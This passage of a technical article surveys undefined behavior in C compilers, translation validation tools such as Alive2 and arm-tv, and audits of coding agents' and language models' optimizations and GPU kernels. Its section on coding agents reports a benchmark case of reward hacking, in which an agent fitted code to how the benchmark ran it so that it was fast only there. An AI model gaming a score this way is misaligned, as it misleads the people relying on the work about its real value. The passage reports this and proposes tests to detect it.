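The largest slowdowns occurred in simdjson, a JSON parsing library. One of its loops reads the same pointer from an object on every iteration. LLVM normally moves this read before the loop, which is legal only if the read is certain to be safe even when the loop runs zero times. Clang usually guarantees this by assuming that a C++ method always receives a complete, properly aligned object. Dropping either part of that assumption keeps the read in the loop and makes the test run 13% slower. With link-time optimization, LLVM can inspect the function's callers and work out the same facts.

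Some of the smaller changes have little to do with UB. One version of jpegxl, an image library, became 7% faster because extra safety checks happened to shift a frequently run loop to a better position in memory. Another version became 2.2% slower because a function that the test never calls had grown by 16 bytes and shifted a loop to a worse position.

In one of the two unrecoverable cases, simdjson's programmers had told the compiler to assume certain conditions. When Popescu and Lopes replaced these assumptions with run-time checks, LLVM could prove only 13 of the 30 conditions, and the program had to test the remaining 17 as it ran. In SQLite, a database, LLVM could no longer assume that a value was properly aligned in memory, so it replaced a single instruction with a call to a library function.

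A language could allow explicit promises like simdjson's and still define what happens when an ordinary addition overflows. That would not satisfy critics such as Kylheku, who objects even to a statement like `unreachable()` and would rather have the program stop if it reaches that statement.

The study does not show that C could do without UB with little loss of speed. Out-of-bounds accesses remained undefined because checking them all would have slowed programs greatly. For uninitialized variables, the researchers only kept LLVM from basing further optimizations on the missing value, which slows programs much less than setting every variable to zero. They tested one compiler on server processors, so the losses could be larger on a small embedded chip. They may also have overlooked some ways in which LLVM exploits UB, and for the five cases in the second row, they estimated the work needed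 but did not carry it out.

Still, the study seriously weakens the argument from speed. The loop from the previous section can run up to 40% faster because signed overflow is undefined, yet none of the 12 cases came from making overflow wrap around. That speedup might still matter a great deal to a programmer whose program spends most of its time in such a loop.

### Can a compiler recognize a mistake?

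Programmers often ask why the compiler doesn't warn them before it deletes a check. Lattner answers in part 3 that nearly all such warnings would be false alarms. Programs contain many conditions that are always true or false, because programmers reuse general-purpose code in places where some of its checks are unnecessary. By the time the optimizer finds one, dozens of passes may have changed the code. To explain the deletion, the compiler would have to reconstruct those steps, and LLVM does not keep the records it would need.

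Warning about every assumption would be useless. In *Infinite loop language lawyering* (2024), a discussion on the news site LWN, one reader estimates that `a[i]++` alone would produce at least five warnings. The compiler assumes, for example, that the pointer is valid and properly aligned and that the addition does not overflow.

Stack's results suggest that a more selective warning can work, because Stack reports only code that the compiler would remove or simplify. It produced 68 reports for Postgres, of which only four concerned redundant code. For Kerberos it produced 11, and the developers fixed all of them. But the analysis is too slow for everyday compilation. It took 62 minutes for the Linux kernel, which took 33 minutes to build. Stack also missed three of ten known examples. Ertl proposes a simpler version in which the compiler translates each program twice, with and without the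 UB-based optimizations, and warns if the machine code differs. This would flag many harmless differences. Ertl would leave developers to sort through them and rely on later refinements to reduce their number.

Warnings do not settle what the compiler should do if nobody fixes the code. Ertl argues that it should translate each C operation to machine code in one consistent way, and keep that translation when it optimizes and in later releases. The compiler does not need to know what the programmer intended to do this. Signed addition would then wrap around on every processor whose addition instruction wraps around, and tested programs would continue to work.

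This rule is practical for arithmetic but works less well for memory errors. Lattner describes programs that work only because an unset variable happens to contain zero, or because a write past the end of an array hits a variable that the program no longer needs. Such a program can fail when a new compiler version places variables differently. To keep every such program working, compiler developers could never change how the compiler arranges data in memory.

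*Operational semantics and high-level vs low-level*, a post on a forum for developers of the Rust language, argues more generally that new optimizations are possible only because a language leaves some behavior open. If no program's result could ever change, compiler writers could never add another optimization. Ertl avoids the most extreme version of this objection by requiring compilers to preserve only input and output, not running time, but a misplaced write can still change the output.

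Compiler writers also guess what programmers mean more often than the premise suggests. According to Lattner, Clang used to treat code that writes to a null pointer as unreachable and delete it. Its developers found that people do make this mistake and that the results were very hard to debug, so Clang now inserts an instruction that stops the program. Popescu and Lopes report that, by default, Clang does not assume that variables of an enumerated type stay within their expected range, because many programs break that rule.

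Ertl complains that compiler writers apply such care selectively. One SPEC program contains a function with UB that GCC compiles as its author intended. Ertl reports that GCC breaks a program outside the benchmark that has the same kind of UB.

### Why C did not get a friendlier dialect

If compiler writers already protect some programs with undefined behavior, they could write down which ones and apply the same rules everywhere. Regehr and two colleagues tried to start this by proposing Friendly C, a dialect in which old code would keep working and hidden bugs would stay harmless even as optimizers improved. By the end of 2015, Regehr had given up on finding a version that a group of C experts could accept.

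The experts disagreed even about details that Regehr had considered uncontroversial. For example, several people objected to making C's `memcpy` function behave like `memmove`, as Friendly C would have done. Both functions copy a block of memory, but `memcpy` has undefined behavior if the original and the copy overlap, while `memmove` handles the overlap correctly.

Agreeing on the result of shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places was harder, because programs already depended on different results. Many programs written for ARM processors would fail if the result were anything but 0, while many written for x86 need the original number. Either choice would break code on one of the two processors or require extra instructions. Regehr considered doing whatever an old version of GCC had done on each processor, which is close to Ertl's rule, but the same program would then have behaved differently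 on different machines. Agreeing on the result of an out-of-bounds access looked even harder.

Regehr did not want a family of dialects, each for a small audience. He still hoped that an influential group, such as the Android team, would choose a dialect for its own code without waiting for a consensus, and that others would adopt it.

Some programmers want a mechanical rule instead. In the LWN discussion, one reader proposes that whenever GCC's developers have had to add an option to keep existing programs working, they should make that option the default and the C committee should change the standard to match. Another reader points out that GCC offers both `-fwrapv`, which makes signed overflow wrap around, and `-ftrapv`, which makes it stop the program. The first reader suggests adopting whichever option came first. A third reader complains that developers want every optimization that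 helps their own program, even if it breaks someone else's, but none that breaks their own.

### Flags, new standards and Rust

In practice, programmers who reject the default rules choose their own. GCC and Clang both offer these options:

| Option | What the compiler may no longer assume |
|---|---|
| `-fwrapv` | That signed arithmetic never overflows |
| `-fno-strict-aliasing` | That programs obey the type rules |
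| `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` | That a pointer the program has used cannot be null |

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, and the other kernel developers do not accept the default rules for their own code. They build the kernel with the option that makes signed overflow wrap around and with the other two options in the table.

The options do not cover every kind of undefined behavior. Wang and colleagues noted in 2013 that GCC had none for shifts or division, and Popescu and Lopes had to write most of the options they used. Defining the result of an overflow also does not make it correct. If the calculation of a buffer's size wraps around, the buffer is still too small. Lattner adds that anyone who relies on these options is writing a dialect of C that other compilers may not support. Both compilers still leave all three off by default on ordinary computers,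 so programmers who don't know about them get no protection.

Reading a local variable before setting it used to be undefined behavior in C++. The C++26 standard classifies it as erroneous behavior instead, which means that the program is wrong but its behavior is still defined. The compiler must give the variable some fixed value. It may warn about the error or stop the program, but it may not optimize as if the error never happens. Programmers can opt out for a particular variable, such as a large array that they are about to fill, to avoid the time it takes to set it in advance. Popescu and Lopes cite reported slowdowns of 4% for the Linux kernel and 13% for a set of benchmarks when compilers set all local variables to zero.

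Erroneous behavior could avoid the disagreement that stopped Friendly C. If the standard made wraparound the correct result of an overflow, tools could no longer treat every overflow as a mistake. If it made overflow erroneous instead, tools could still report it as a mistake, and the optimizer could not use it to delete a check. But signed overflow and reading through a null pointer remain undefined in C++26 and in the committee's plans for the next C standard.

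In Rust, by contrast, code that does not use the keyword `unsafe` should have no UB unless the compiler or a library contains a bug. When a signed integer overflows, a debug build stops the program and an optimized build, by default, wraps the value around. The program checks array accesses as it runs unless the compiler can prove them safe, and the language's rules prevent ordinary code from creating an invalid pointer.

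In safe Rust, the compiler has to prevent UB, a task that C leaves to the programmer. The dispute continues over `unsafe` code, where programmers can still introduce UB and the compiler assumes that they don't. Rust also doesn't help the C programs that people already depend on, unless somebody rewrites them.

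## Checking each optimization with translation validation

A bug can make a compiler do something it shouldn't, even when everyone agrees on what it may do. Lopes and colleagues put LLVM at about 2.6 million lines of C++, and a mistake in any pass can silently turn a correct program into a wrong one, an error compiler developers call a miscompilation.

Compiler developers can guard against incorrect optimizations in three ways: test the compiler on many programs, prove once that it is correct for every program, or check each rewrite after the compiler makes it. The last approach, called translation validation, requires a definition of what a rewrite must preserve, but it does not depend on how the optimizer produced the rewrite.

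### Testing with random programs

In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues described Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs for testing compilers. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so they used differential testing, which means compiling the same program with several compilers, running each version and comparing the results. If one version prints 17 and the others print 12, at least one compiler is wrong. The program must not contain undefined behavior or depend on choices the C standard leaves to the compiler, because two correct compilers could then disagree.

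Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, quotes the results of a team that tested compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to their developers. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

However, differential testing finds a miscompilation only if a test run reaches it. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles et al., 2025) points out that each comparison covers a single path through the compiled code, while translation validation accounts for all possible runs. If a rewrite is wrong for just one value of a 64-bit input, a random test will almost certainly miss it.

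### Checking one translation at a time

A proof like CompCert's covers every input, but because it is about the compiler's own code, developers have to redo it after every change, even a minor one. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman argued in *Translation Validation* (1998) that this tends to freeze a compiler's design. They proposed checking the result of each run instead of verifying the compiler.

They tried this on a compiler that translates SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. One of their examples is a program that reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number, so its output might begin 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. Each step of the countdown happens all at once in SIGNAL but takes several statements in C, and halfway through a step the C variables match no state of the SIGNAL program. The two programs' variables always correspond at one point in the C code, just after it writes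 the output, so the check compares them only there.

A program called the analyzer tries to prove that the C code refines the SIGNAL program. If it fails, it produces a counterexample, a run in which the C code behaves differently. If it succeeds, it outputs the proof, and a second program, the checker, checks each step. The checker is so simple that people can verify it almost by reading it. This keeps the amount of code that must be trusted small, because the checker should catch any mistake in the analyzer's proof.

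Necula's *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (2000) applied the idea to GCC, which wasn't designed for it. The validator compared the intermediate code before and after each pass. It first had to work out which places in the two versions correspond and which variables should be equal there. For example, if GCC had moved the variable `n` from a register to memory, the validator had to match the register in the old version to the memory location in the new one. It found these matches using a few rules of thumb about what GCC's passes usually do.

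Necula ran the validator while compiling GCC, which had 5,909 functions, and the Linux kernel, which had 2,627. The validator had roughly 10,500 lines of code, about the size of a single GCC pass, and checking a pass took about four times as long as running it.

The main problem was false alarms. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so any validator must sometimes fail to confirm a correct rewrite. These failures were rare for most passes, but for some they happened in about 10% of functions. Necula also tried the validator on two known GCC bugs, and it raised an alarm for both. In one case, it also raised three false alarms in a program only 100 lines long. Necula concluded that the tool would not be practical until it produced fewer false alarms.

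### Certificates from the optimizer

Necula's validator has to infer what the optimizer did. *Credible Compilation* (Rinard, 1999) has the optimizer supply this information itself. Each rewrite comes with a certificate, here a proof that the target produces the same result as the source, and a simple checker verifies the proof.

Rinard's example is equivalent to this program, in which only the final value of `g` matters:

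```c
x = 1;
y = 2;
while (i < 24) {
    i = i + x + y;
    g = 2 * i;
}
```

The compiler replaces `i + x + y` with `i + 3`. Its certificate has two parts:

1. **The analysis is right.** Whenever the program reaches the addition, `x` is 1 and `y` is 2. The checker confirms that this holds when the loop begins and that no round of the loop changes it.
2. **The rewrite is right.** At the start of each round, `i` and `g` have the same values in the source and the target. The checker assumes this for one round. The source then adds 1 + 2 and the target adds 3, so the values are still equal at the start of the next round, and also when the loop ends.

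The checker does not have to find these facts, only to confirm them, so it can be much simpler than the optimizer.

If a certificate fails, the compiler discards the rewrite. Rinard argues that this would change how people build compilers, because nobody would need to trust the author of a pass. Developers could download passes from strangers, or ship a hastily written one that works only in common cases. They could also write speculative passes that skip the analysis before a rewrite and leave the checker to reject incorrect rewrites. By the same logic, a compiler could accept rewrites from an unpredictable source such as a language model, as long as the model also supplied proofs.

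The disadvantage is that someone has to extend every pass to produce certificates, whereas Necula's method works on an unmodified compiler. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) extended two of LLVM's optimizations this way, used a checker they had proved correct, and found four new miscompilation bugs.

In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy considers a validator with a machine-checked proof that whenever it accepts a source and a target program, the target preserves the source's behavior. Combining this validator with an unverified compiler gives a guarantee as strong as a verified compiler's. The approach makes sense when the validator is smaller and simpler than the optimizer. Leroy mentions two optimizations for CompCert that use it, one of which reorders machine instructions.

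### How Alive2 checks a rewrite

Alive2 works with LLVM as it is and does not need certificates. It checks a rewrite in four steps:

1. It takes one function in LLVM's IR before and after a pass. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, so that no loops remain.
2. It translates both versions into logical formulas. For each variable, one formula gives the value and another states when that value is poison, LLVM's marker for an invalid result. Further formulas describe the final contents of memory and the inputs that lead to UB.
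3. It combines the formulas into a single question: is there an input on which the target can do something the source did not allow?
4. It passes the question to Z3, a solver that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.

Write S(*i*) for the set of results that the source allows on input *i*, and T(*i*) for the set of results that the target can produce. Z3 looks for an input *i* and a result *r* such that

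*r* ∈ T(*i*) and *r* ∉ S(*i*)

If no counterexample exists, T(*i*) ⊆ S(*i*) for every input, which is refinement. If the source has undefined behavior on some input, S(*i*) contains every possible result, so that input cannot be a counterexample.

If Z3 proves that no input is a counterexample to the rewrite, Alive2 reports that the rewrite seems correct. If Z3 finds a counterexample, Alive2 prints it with the intermediate values in both versions. If Z3 runs out of time or memory, or the function uses a feature that Alive2 does not support, the check may be inconclusive.

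In practice, Alive2 splits the question into several simpler checks, such as whether the target has UB where the source has none, whether it returns poison where the source returns a proper value, and whether the two return different values. This makes the solver's work easier and the error messages more specific.

Lopes and colleagues describe a bug that shows how this works. A function adds four signed 8-bit numbers, which can range from −128 to 127. One of LLVM's passes changed the order of the additions:

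```text
source:  r = ((a + b) + c) + d
target:  r = (a + c) + (b + d)
```

The new order is faster because a processor can compute `a + c` and `b + d` with a single instruction. In both versions, every addition carried the flag `nsw`, which makes the result poison if it overflows. Take `a` = 100, `b` = −100, `c` = 100 and `d` = −100:

| Addition | Source | Target with `nsw` | Target without `nsw` |
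|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 + 100 overflows: poison | 100 + 100 wraps around to −56 |
| Second | 0 + 100 = 100 | −100 − 100 overflows: poison | −100 − 100 wraps around to 56 |
| Third | 100 − 100 = 0 | poison | −56 + 56 = 0 |

The source returns 0, but the target with the flags returns poison, so the rewrite is wrong. The developers fixed it by dropping the flags from the target.

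The corrected rewrite passes for every input. If any addition in the source overflows, the source returns poison and the target may return anything. If none overflows, the source returns the true sum. Additions that wrap around, in any order, can differ from the true sum only by a multiple of 256. Since the true sum is in range, the target returns it too. Z3 works on the formulas, so it does not need to try the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs one by one.

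Running the faulty target would probably not reveal the bug, because an ordinary processor wraps around and returns 0, as in the last column. The danger, as with the merged `if` conditions earlier, is that later passes may rely on the flags.

### What a passing check does not cover

A rewrite may still be wrong when Alive2 reports no problem, because Alive2 doesn't check every behavior. This is clearest with loops, which it unrolls only a limited number of times. If it unrolls a loop eight times, it will miss a bug that appears only in the tenth iteration. Some passes combine 32 iterations of a loop into one, so Alive2 has to unroll the source at least 64 times to cover two iterations of the target. Unrolling further finds more bugs, but the formulas grow and Z3 runs out of time or memory more often.

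Alive2 also analyzes one function at a time. According to Lopes and Regehr, it therefore cannot check a pass that copies a function's body into its callers or removes a global variable that no function uses.

Alive2 also does not support some LLVM features. At publication in 2021, it supported only 54 of the 258 built-in operations that LLVM offers on every processor. It assumes that an unsupported operation could return anything and change any memory. If a counterexample depends on that assumption, Alive2 does not report it as a bug, because its developers did not want to waste other people's time with false alarms.

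Finally, Alive2 itself may be wrong. Its trusted base includes its own 23,000 lines of C++, the Z3 solver and the part of LLVM that reads IR files. While developing Alive2, the team found six bugs in Z3 that could make the solver give wrong answers.

To find out how often Alive2 misses bugs, Lopes and colleagues randomly chose 36 faulty LLVM rewrites that other people had reported. Alive2 caught 29. It missed five of the other seven because it assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables. Of the remaining two, one involved an infinite loop and the other a loop that needs about 65,000 iterations. When the team altered the seven examples to avoid these limitations, Alive2 found six of the bugs but could not resolve the seventh within an hour.

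Real programs cause more trouble than small examples. The team compiled five programs, including the compression tool gzip and the database SQLite, and checked about 24,000 cases in which LLVM had changed a function. Adding up their results gives these shares:

| Outcome | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Correct, within Alive2's limits | 22% |
| Wrong | 0.3% (84 cases) |
| Z3 ran out of time or memory | 25% |
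| Unsupported feature | 53% |

More computing time would not have helped much. When the team raised Z3's limit from one minute per query to five, the number of changes it could prove correct rose by less than 5%. Alive2 could therefore neither prove nor refute most optimizations in an ordinary program.

### Bugs in tests that passed

Alive2 has been most productive at finding bugs when run on LLVM's own unit tests, even though the developers rarely let a failing test into the main version of LLVM. These tests are short and usually involve only one or a few passes. About 36,000 of the functions in them exercise rewrites of the IR.

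But the tests check very little. A test for replacing division by a power of two with a shift, which moves a number's binary digits to the right, might confirm only that the output contains a shift instruction, not that the new code gives the right answer. If the developer has misunderstood a corner case, the expected output may contain the same mistake. Lopes and colleagues kept the input programs, ignored the expected outputs and used Alive2 to compare each function before and after optimization.

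Alive2 reported 121 failures. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail when another tool interferes. The largest group, 43 failures, came from rewrites that are wrong when a value is `undef`, LLVM's older marker for an arbitrary value. Another 18 came from rewrites that introduced a branch on `undef` or poison, which is UB. The team reported 47 new bugs, and 28 had been fixed in LLVM by the time of publication. The team wrote seven of the fixes, and LLVM's developers wrote the rest, in several cases using Alive2 to check them.

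### Deciding what the IR means

A validator is only as reliable as its definition of the language. LLVM's official definition is the Language Reference, an English document that was vague or contradictory in places. Alive2's developers had to resolve those problems to turn the document into formulas.

The worst disagreement concerned an instruction called `select`. `select c, x, y` returns `x` if `c` is true and `y` if it is false, much like `c ? x : y` in C. The Language Reference did not make clear how `select` should treat poison. For example, if `c` is false and `x` is poison, the result could be either `y` or poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible rules for `select` and poison, and Alive2 showed that LLVM was following several of them at once in different parts of the compiler.

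Two kinds of rewrite conflicted directly:

- Some passes replaced `select x, y, false` with `x & y`. If `x` is false and `y` is poison, the `&` returns poison. The rewrite is therefore correct only if `select` also returns poison in this case, although it did not choose `y`.
- Other passes turned a simple `if` statement into a `select`. An `if` never touches the value on the path it does not take, so this is correct only if `select` ignores the value it does not choose.

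Each rewrite made sense to the people who wrote it, but together they led LLVM to miscompile real programs. Fixing one faulty line was not enough, so the developers had to compare the possible rules, agree on the one with the best tradeoffs, and change the passes that assumed a different one. They settled on the rule that `select` ignores the value it does not choose. Under that rule, replacing `select` with `&` was wrong, but several other optimizations and the backend had come to expect the `&`. Lopes and Regehr call this a recurring balancing act in LLVM.

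Sometimes Alive2's model had to change. LLVM's `shufflevector` instruction builds a new list of values by picking elements from two others. Lopes and colleagues believed that if the program left open which element to pick, poison in the inputs would spread to the result, so they reported several optimizations as wrong. LLVM's developers discussed the reports and decided that poison does not spread in this case, which meant the optimizations were correct.

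The team accepts this and insists only that LLVM follow some definition consistently, even if it isn't the team's formal one. Their work led to eight changes to the Language Reference, five of which they wrote.

Some questions remained open because every answer had a drawback. For example, when a program reinterprets a NaN as an integer, LLVM could guarantee that its bits stay the same or allow them to change, but either choice would make some existing optimizations wrong.

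LLVM's developers had a written specification, years of experience and thousands of tests, yet they did not know that they disagreed about `select` until they used a tool to check their passes against a single definition. People who rely on an English specification and a test suite should probably expect similar gaps. The developers still had to choose the definition themselves, but each counterexample showed them that they had to change either the pass or the definition.

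### From the IR to machine code

Alive2 checks rewrites within the IR. LLVM's backend then turns the IR into machine code and performs many optimizations of its own. Berger and colleagues extended the method to the 64-bit ARM backend, which generates code for billions of phones. After LLVM compiles a function, their tool, arm-tv, translates the ARM instructions back into IR and uses Alive2 to check that the result refines the original.

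Between April 2022 and July 2025 they reported 46 miscompilation bugs, 41 of which LLVM's developers have fixed. They found most by running arm-tv on programs that other tools had generated at random or by altering LLVM's tests. The two methods complement each other because random generation supplies unusual programs and arm-tv checks each one for all inputs.

Some of the bugs were simple. One function computed `(x | 65536) & 1520220788`, where `|` and `&` combine the binary digits of two numbers. The compiled code returned `x` unchanged for every input, so for `x` = 1 it returned 1 instead of the correct answer, 0. An ordinary test of this function would have caught the mistake.

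Another bug would have been much harder to find by testing. A function loads a list of 16 bytes from memory, replaces the byte at position `i` and stores the list again. If `i` is 20, that position doesn't exist, so the list becomes poison, but the rest of memory should stay unchanged. LLVM had shortened the three steps to a single instruction that writes one byte at the list's address plus `i`. When `i` is 20, this instruction overwrites memory outside the list, which an attacker might be able to exploit. In a differential test, somebody would have to notice the damaged byte and trace it back to the compiler. The developers fixed the bug by keeping only the last four binary digits of `i`, which turns 20 into 4. The write then stays inside the list, which is already meaningless, so it does no further harm.

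A third case also involved an unwritten rule. When one function passes a true-or-false value to another, both must agree on how a 32-bit register represents it. ARM's conventions and LLVM's own rules each covered part of the question, but nothing stated which took precedence, so true could arrive as either −1 or 1. LLVM's two ARM code generators used different readings. The developers agreed on −1 and changed the generator that used 1. Berger and colleagues changed arm-tv, which had also used 1.

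Like Alive2, arm-tv works less well on larger code. In a run on 87,738 functions from the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmark, it found no miscompilations, but about 40% of the checks timed out, compared with 3% for LLVM's unit tests. The project began after an engineer at a carmaker said the company would like to use the newest version of LLVM for safety-critical software. Berger and colleagues write that they have not yet fully reached the goal of a tool that would make this safe.

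LLVM's developers use Alive2 in their daily work. Anyone can paste a source and a target into its website, run the check and share a link to the result. More than 900 issues in LLVM's public tracker contain such links.

### Keeping the original when a check fails

Alive2 and arm-tv report problems to people, who then fix the compiler. A compiler can also act on the result of a check immediately. Tristan, Govereau and Morrisett (2011), in *Evaluating Value-Graph Translation Validation for LLVM*, built a tool called LLVM-MD that wraps LLVM's optimizer in a simple rule:

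```text
optimize the program
for each function:
    if the validator cannot confirm the optimized version:
        put the original version back
```

Their validator simplifies both versions until they look the same. Suppose the source computes `x1 = 3 + 3`, then `x2 = a * x1`, then `x3 = x2 + x2`. The target computes `y1 = a * 6` and then `y2 = y1 << 1`, which shifts the binary digits one place to the left, doubling the number. The validator replaces each variable with its definition, then simplifies `3 + 3` to `6` and rewrites any sum of a number with itself as a shift. Both versions become `(a * 6) << 1`, so it accepts the change.

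With this rule, a false alarm loses the speedup but cannot make the program wrong. In one example, LLVM moved a call to `strlen`, which returns the length of a string, out of a loop. The validator had no rule for `strlen` and could not confirm the change, so the program keeps its original code and calls `strlen` on every iteration.

Tristan and colleagues ran seven of LLVM's optimizations on SQLite and eleven programs from an older SPEC benchmark. The validator confirmed the result for about 80% of functions. If it can't confirm even one change, the tool discards all the optimizations in that function, even if the others were correct.

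How much of the speedup remains depends on how often the validator confirms a change. The rule treats "no answer" like a counterexample, since neither confirms the change. If LLVM had applied the rule to Alive2's results for gzip, SQLite and the other three programs, it would have rejected nearly four out of five changes, although Alive2 found a fault in only 0.3% of them.

The rule also protects only against the differences the validator checks for. LLVM-MD's guarantee covers only runs in which the source program finishes without a run-time error. If a program is meant to run forever or crashes on some input, the optimized version might behave differently and still pass validation.

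A compiler from C to machine code cannot put the original back in this way, because a processor cannot run C. In Leroy's version of the rule, the compiler therefore stops with an error when the validator rejects the result. A coding agent usually edits a program that already works, so it can fall back on the version from before the edit.

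## What coding agents break when they speed up code

Reverting to the old version helps only if somebody notices that the new one is wrong. Most agents rely on tests to catch errors, but the accepted fixes that Qi and colleagues reran often behaved differently on untested inputs. Some such changes are faults, while others may be what the program's owner wanted, so a count of changed programs is hard to interpret without knowing what caused the changes.

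### Mistakes, reward hacking and specialization

An agent may break unstated behavior by mistake. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sped up a Python package for network addresses by rewriting calculations as bit shifts. The faster version failed 3 of 1,567 checks because the agent had broken some obscure rules about subnet masks, the numbers that mark which part of an address identifies the network. The agent had the original code but not the checks, so it had to work out which behavior mattered.

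Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. In one case from *PERFOPT-Bench*, an agent studied how the benchmark ran the program and then fitted the code to those conditions. The program became extremely fast in the benchmark but would not have been much use outside it.

Specializing code for a known workload can look similar but be good engineering. Suppose a hospital's image server receives only 512 × 512 pixel scans. A developer may replace its general resizing routine with one that handles only this size. The new routine does less than the old one, but the hospital knows this and doesn't need the rest.

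The researchers behind *PERFOPT-Bench* suggest a test for telling reward hacking from real optimization. Replace the benchmark's inputs with equivalent ones, and a real optimization should still bring a similar benefit. This test would not catch the mistake about subnet masks, because the package is still faster on new addresses. For that, one also has to ask whether the program's owner agreed to the change:

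| Cause of the change | Speed on new inputs of the same kind | Where results differ | Did the owner agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Still faster | On inputs the agent overlooked | No |
| Reward hacking | Little or no real gain | Often as soon as the inputs change | No |
| Specialization | Still faster | Only outside the known workload | Yes |

By this test, reversing the order of tied customers in `top_customers` is a mistake, because the function is still faster on next month's orders and nobody at the shop agreed to the change.

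Neither question requires guessing what the agent intended, though some cases are still borderline. *PERFOPT-Bench* combines hidden tests and logs with an expert's judgment, because the same change can be a valid specialization for one workload and a shortcut for another.

### What the usual test of a GPU kernel misses

Much of the evidence about machine-written optimizations concerns GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a GPU, a processor that performs the same operation on many pieces of data at once. Neural networks spend most of their running time in these kernels, so even a modest speedup can save a lot of money. In a typical task, a model receives a module written in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and has to write a faster kernel that can replace it.

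KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, originally compared the two on five random inputs, all of the same size. If the module returns *y* and the kernel returns *x*, the kernel passes when

|*x* − *y*| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |*y*|

Some tolerance is necessary because a fast kernel usually adds numbers in a different order and so rounds differently. But if the correct answer is 0.005, a kernel that returns 0 also passes.

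Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested how much a check of this type can miss. Sarkar collected 15 correct kernels and wrote nine faulty ones, each with an error that language models are known to make. The usual check accepted all nine faulty kernels. A stricter check, which varied the input sizes and compared the results with a more precise calculation, rejected all nine and accepted the 15 correct ones.

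One of the errors was in a kernel for softmax, a function that turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Softmax computes *e* to the power of each number and divides by the sum of the results. The GPU reads the row in a block whose size is a power of two, so a row of three numbers leaves one of four places empty. The kernel has to fill the empty place with −∞, because *e* to the power of −∞ is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The faulty version fills it with 0, which adds *e*⁰, or 1, to the sum. For the row 0, 0, 0, it returns ¼ for each number instead of ⅓.

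When a row has 256 numbers, every place is filled and the kernel is correct. It passed all ten trials with regular sizes like this one and failed six of ten with irregular sizes. A benchmark that tests only one size will miss this error if that size is regular.

Other planted errors produced wrong results at almost every size. One kernel left out a factor of one half, which doubled its results. Sarkar explains that the usual check missed such errors because its tolerance was too loose, and it must have been very loose to accept doubled results. Because Sarkar planted all the errors, the experiment doesn't measure how often models make them.

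### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, studied kernels that language models had written. They took the kernels from a public dataset of 8,920 examples meant for training models to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. They selected common operations, such as matrix multiplication and sums, and removed kernels that failed for reasons unrelated to their results, such as an incompatible compiler. This left 2,638 kernels that the dataset's own pipeline had accepted. The dataset doesn't directly record whether a kernel passed the correctness check, so Shah and Shrestha counted a kernel as accepted if the pipeline had recorded a speedup for it.

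They wrote twelve tests, ten of which applied to this dataset. Each test checks one property that a correct replacement should have, which they called a contract. For tests that need a tolerance, they set it as generously as they could justify. Other tests need none, such as the one that checks whether a kernel returns the same bytes when it runs again on the same input. They did not count a kernel's failure on an input that the PyTorch module itself could not handle.

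Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% broke at least one contract, and 39.5% failed in a way that no tolerance could excuse. These were the most informative tests:

| What the kernel should do | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels to which the test applied |
|---|---|---|
| Return NaN or infinity wherever the module does | 868 | 34.2% |
| Return correct values on varied inputs, including very large and very small numbers | 608 | 23.6% |
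| Work for other array sizes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep a precise running total when the inputs have low precision | 352 | 13.8% |
| Return identical output on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |

One matrix multiplication kernel shows how a fault can produce the speedup. It was recorded as four times as fast as the module, but it returned its result in the same memory on every call, so a second call overwrote the first result. A test that checks each result before making the next call won't detect this.

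Of the 2,638 kernels, 2,472 passed KernelBench's original check, but 1,487 of those failed at least one of Shah and Shrestha's tests. Only 14 kernels passed Shah and Shrestha's tests but failed KernelBench's check.

A stricter test always rejects more kernels, so Shah and Shrestha checked whether theirs was too strict. They ran it on seven kernels they had written themselves, and all seven passed after they fixed a missing size check that the test had found in one. They had used six of the seven to set the tolerances, which weakens this evidence. They also examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 to be clearly broken and eight to be wrong by an amount that a looser tolerance would allow. The other seven fell outside the scope of the audit, so the 62.1% may be somewhat too high.

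The rate also depends heavily on where the kernels come from. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 kernels from another system, Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer. All failed, mainly because they were designed only for 32-bit numbers and the tests also used 16-bit ones. Supporting only 32-bit numbers is closer to specialization than to a fault. With the precision tests left out, 20.2% still failed, mostly because they did not work for other array sizes, and only one kernel returned wrong values on the varied inputs.

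### Does a replacement have to preserve NaN?

The commonest fault was that a kernel silently replaced NaN or infinity with an ordinary number. This can happen in a very simple kernel. Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. An obvious way to write it is:

```python
y = x if x > 0 else 0.0
```

Any comparison with NaN is false, so if `x` is NaN, this code returns 0. PyTorch's own ReLU returns NaN.

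In a neural network, NaN usually means that a calculation has gone wrong, and developers watch for it. If a kernel turns it into 0, training continues with meaningless numbers and no warning. Two of Shah and Shrestha's bugs produced NaN during development. In one case, NaN appeared around step 250 of a training run and led them to a parameter that had drifted out of range, a problem that would have stayed hidden if a kernel had turned NaN into 0.

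Without this test, the share of kernels that broke a contract falls from 62.1% to 42.9%, and the share with violations that would fail at any tolerance falls from 39.5% to 8.7%.

Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel was meant to replace one particular PyTorch module, so the module defines the contract. If the module passes NaN on and the kernel doesn't, the kernel has changed the operation, even if somebody might consider the change an improvement. A developer could object that nobody asked for NaN handling, since the task was to make a module faster, the accepted tests contained only ordinary numbers, and many users will never pass in anything else.

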